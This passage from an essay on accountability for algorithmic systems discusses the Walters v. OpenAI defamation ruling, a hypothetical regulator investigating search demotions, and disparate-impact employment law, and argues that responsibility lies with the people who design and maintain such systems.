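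Losing that protection doesn't make a company liable for every false sentence. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and people may overlook such warnings on a results page. But when a court considers fault, it looks at human decisions, such as how carefully a company tested its system and what it did after a complaint.

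### When nobody intended the result

A regulator who looks only for a person with bad intentions may end an investigation too early. Suppose she wants to know why Savage's page fell in the search results. If she looks for an employee who meant to silence him, she will probably find nobody and close the case. If she treats the ranking system as something with tendencies of its own, she will ask what else it demotes, and she may find that the adult filter also demotes sex education or political satire. Defenders of agent language can fairly say that it widens scrutiny here. Pichai's statement that nobody intervenes by hand would address whether an employee targeted Savage, but not what else the system demotes.

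She could widen the inquiry in the same way without calling the system an agent. Since 1971, American employment law has let workers challenge a hiring test that disadvantages one group and isn't justified by the job, even if the employer meant no harm. If the test has that effect, the employer must justify using it, and nobody has to describe the test as an agent.

Agent language may still help people notice that there is something to explain, because asking why the algorithm did this prompts them to look for a reason as well as a mechanism. But the algorithm can't defend the use of an adult filter on political speech. The regulator would have to question the engineers who designed the filter, the managers who approved it, and whoever at Google read the complaints and left it unchanged.
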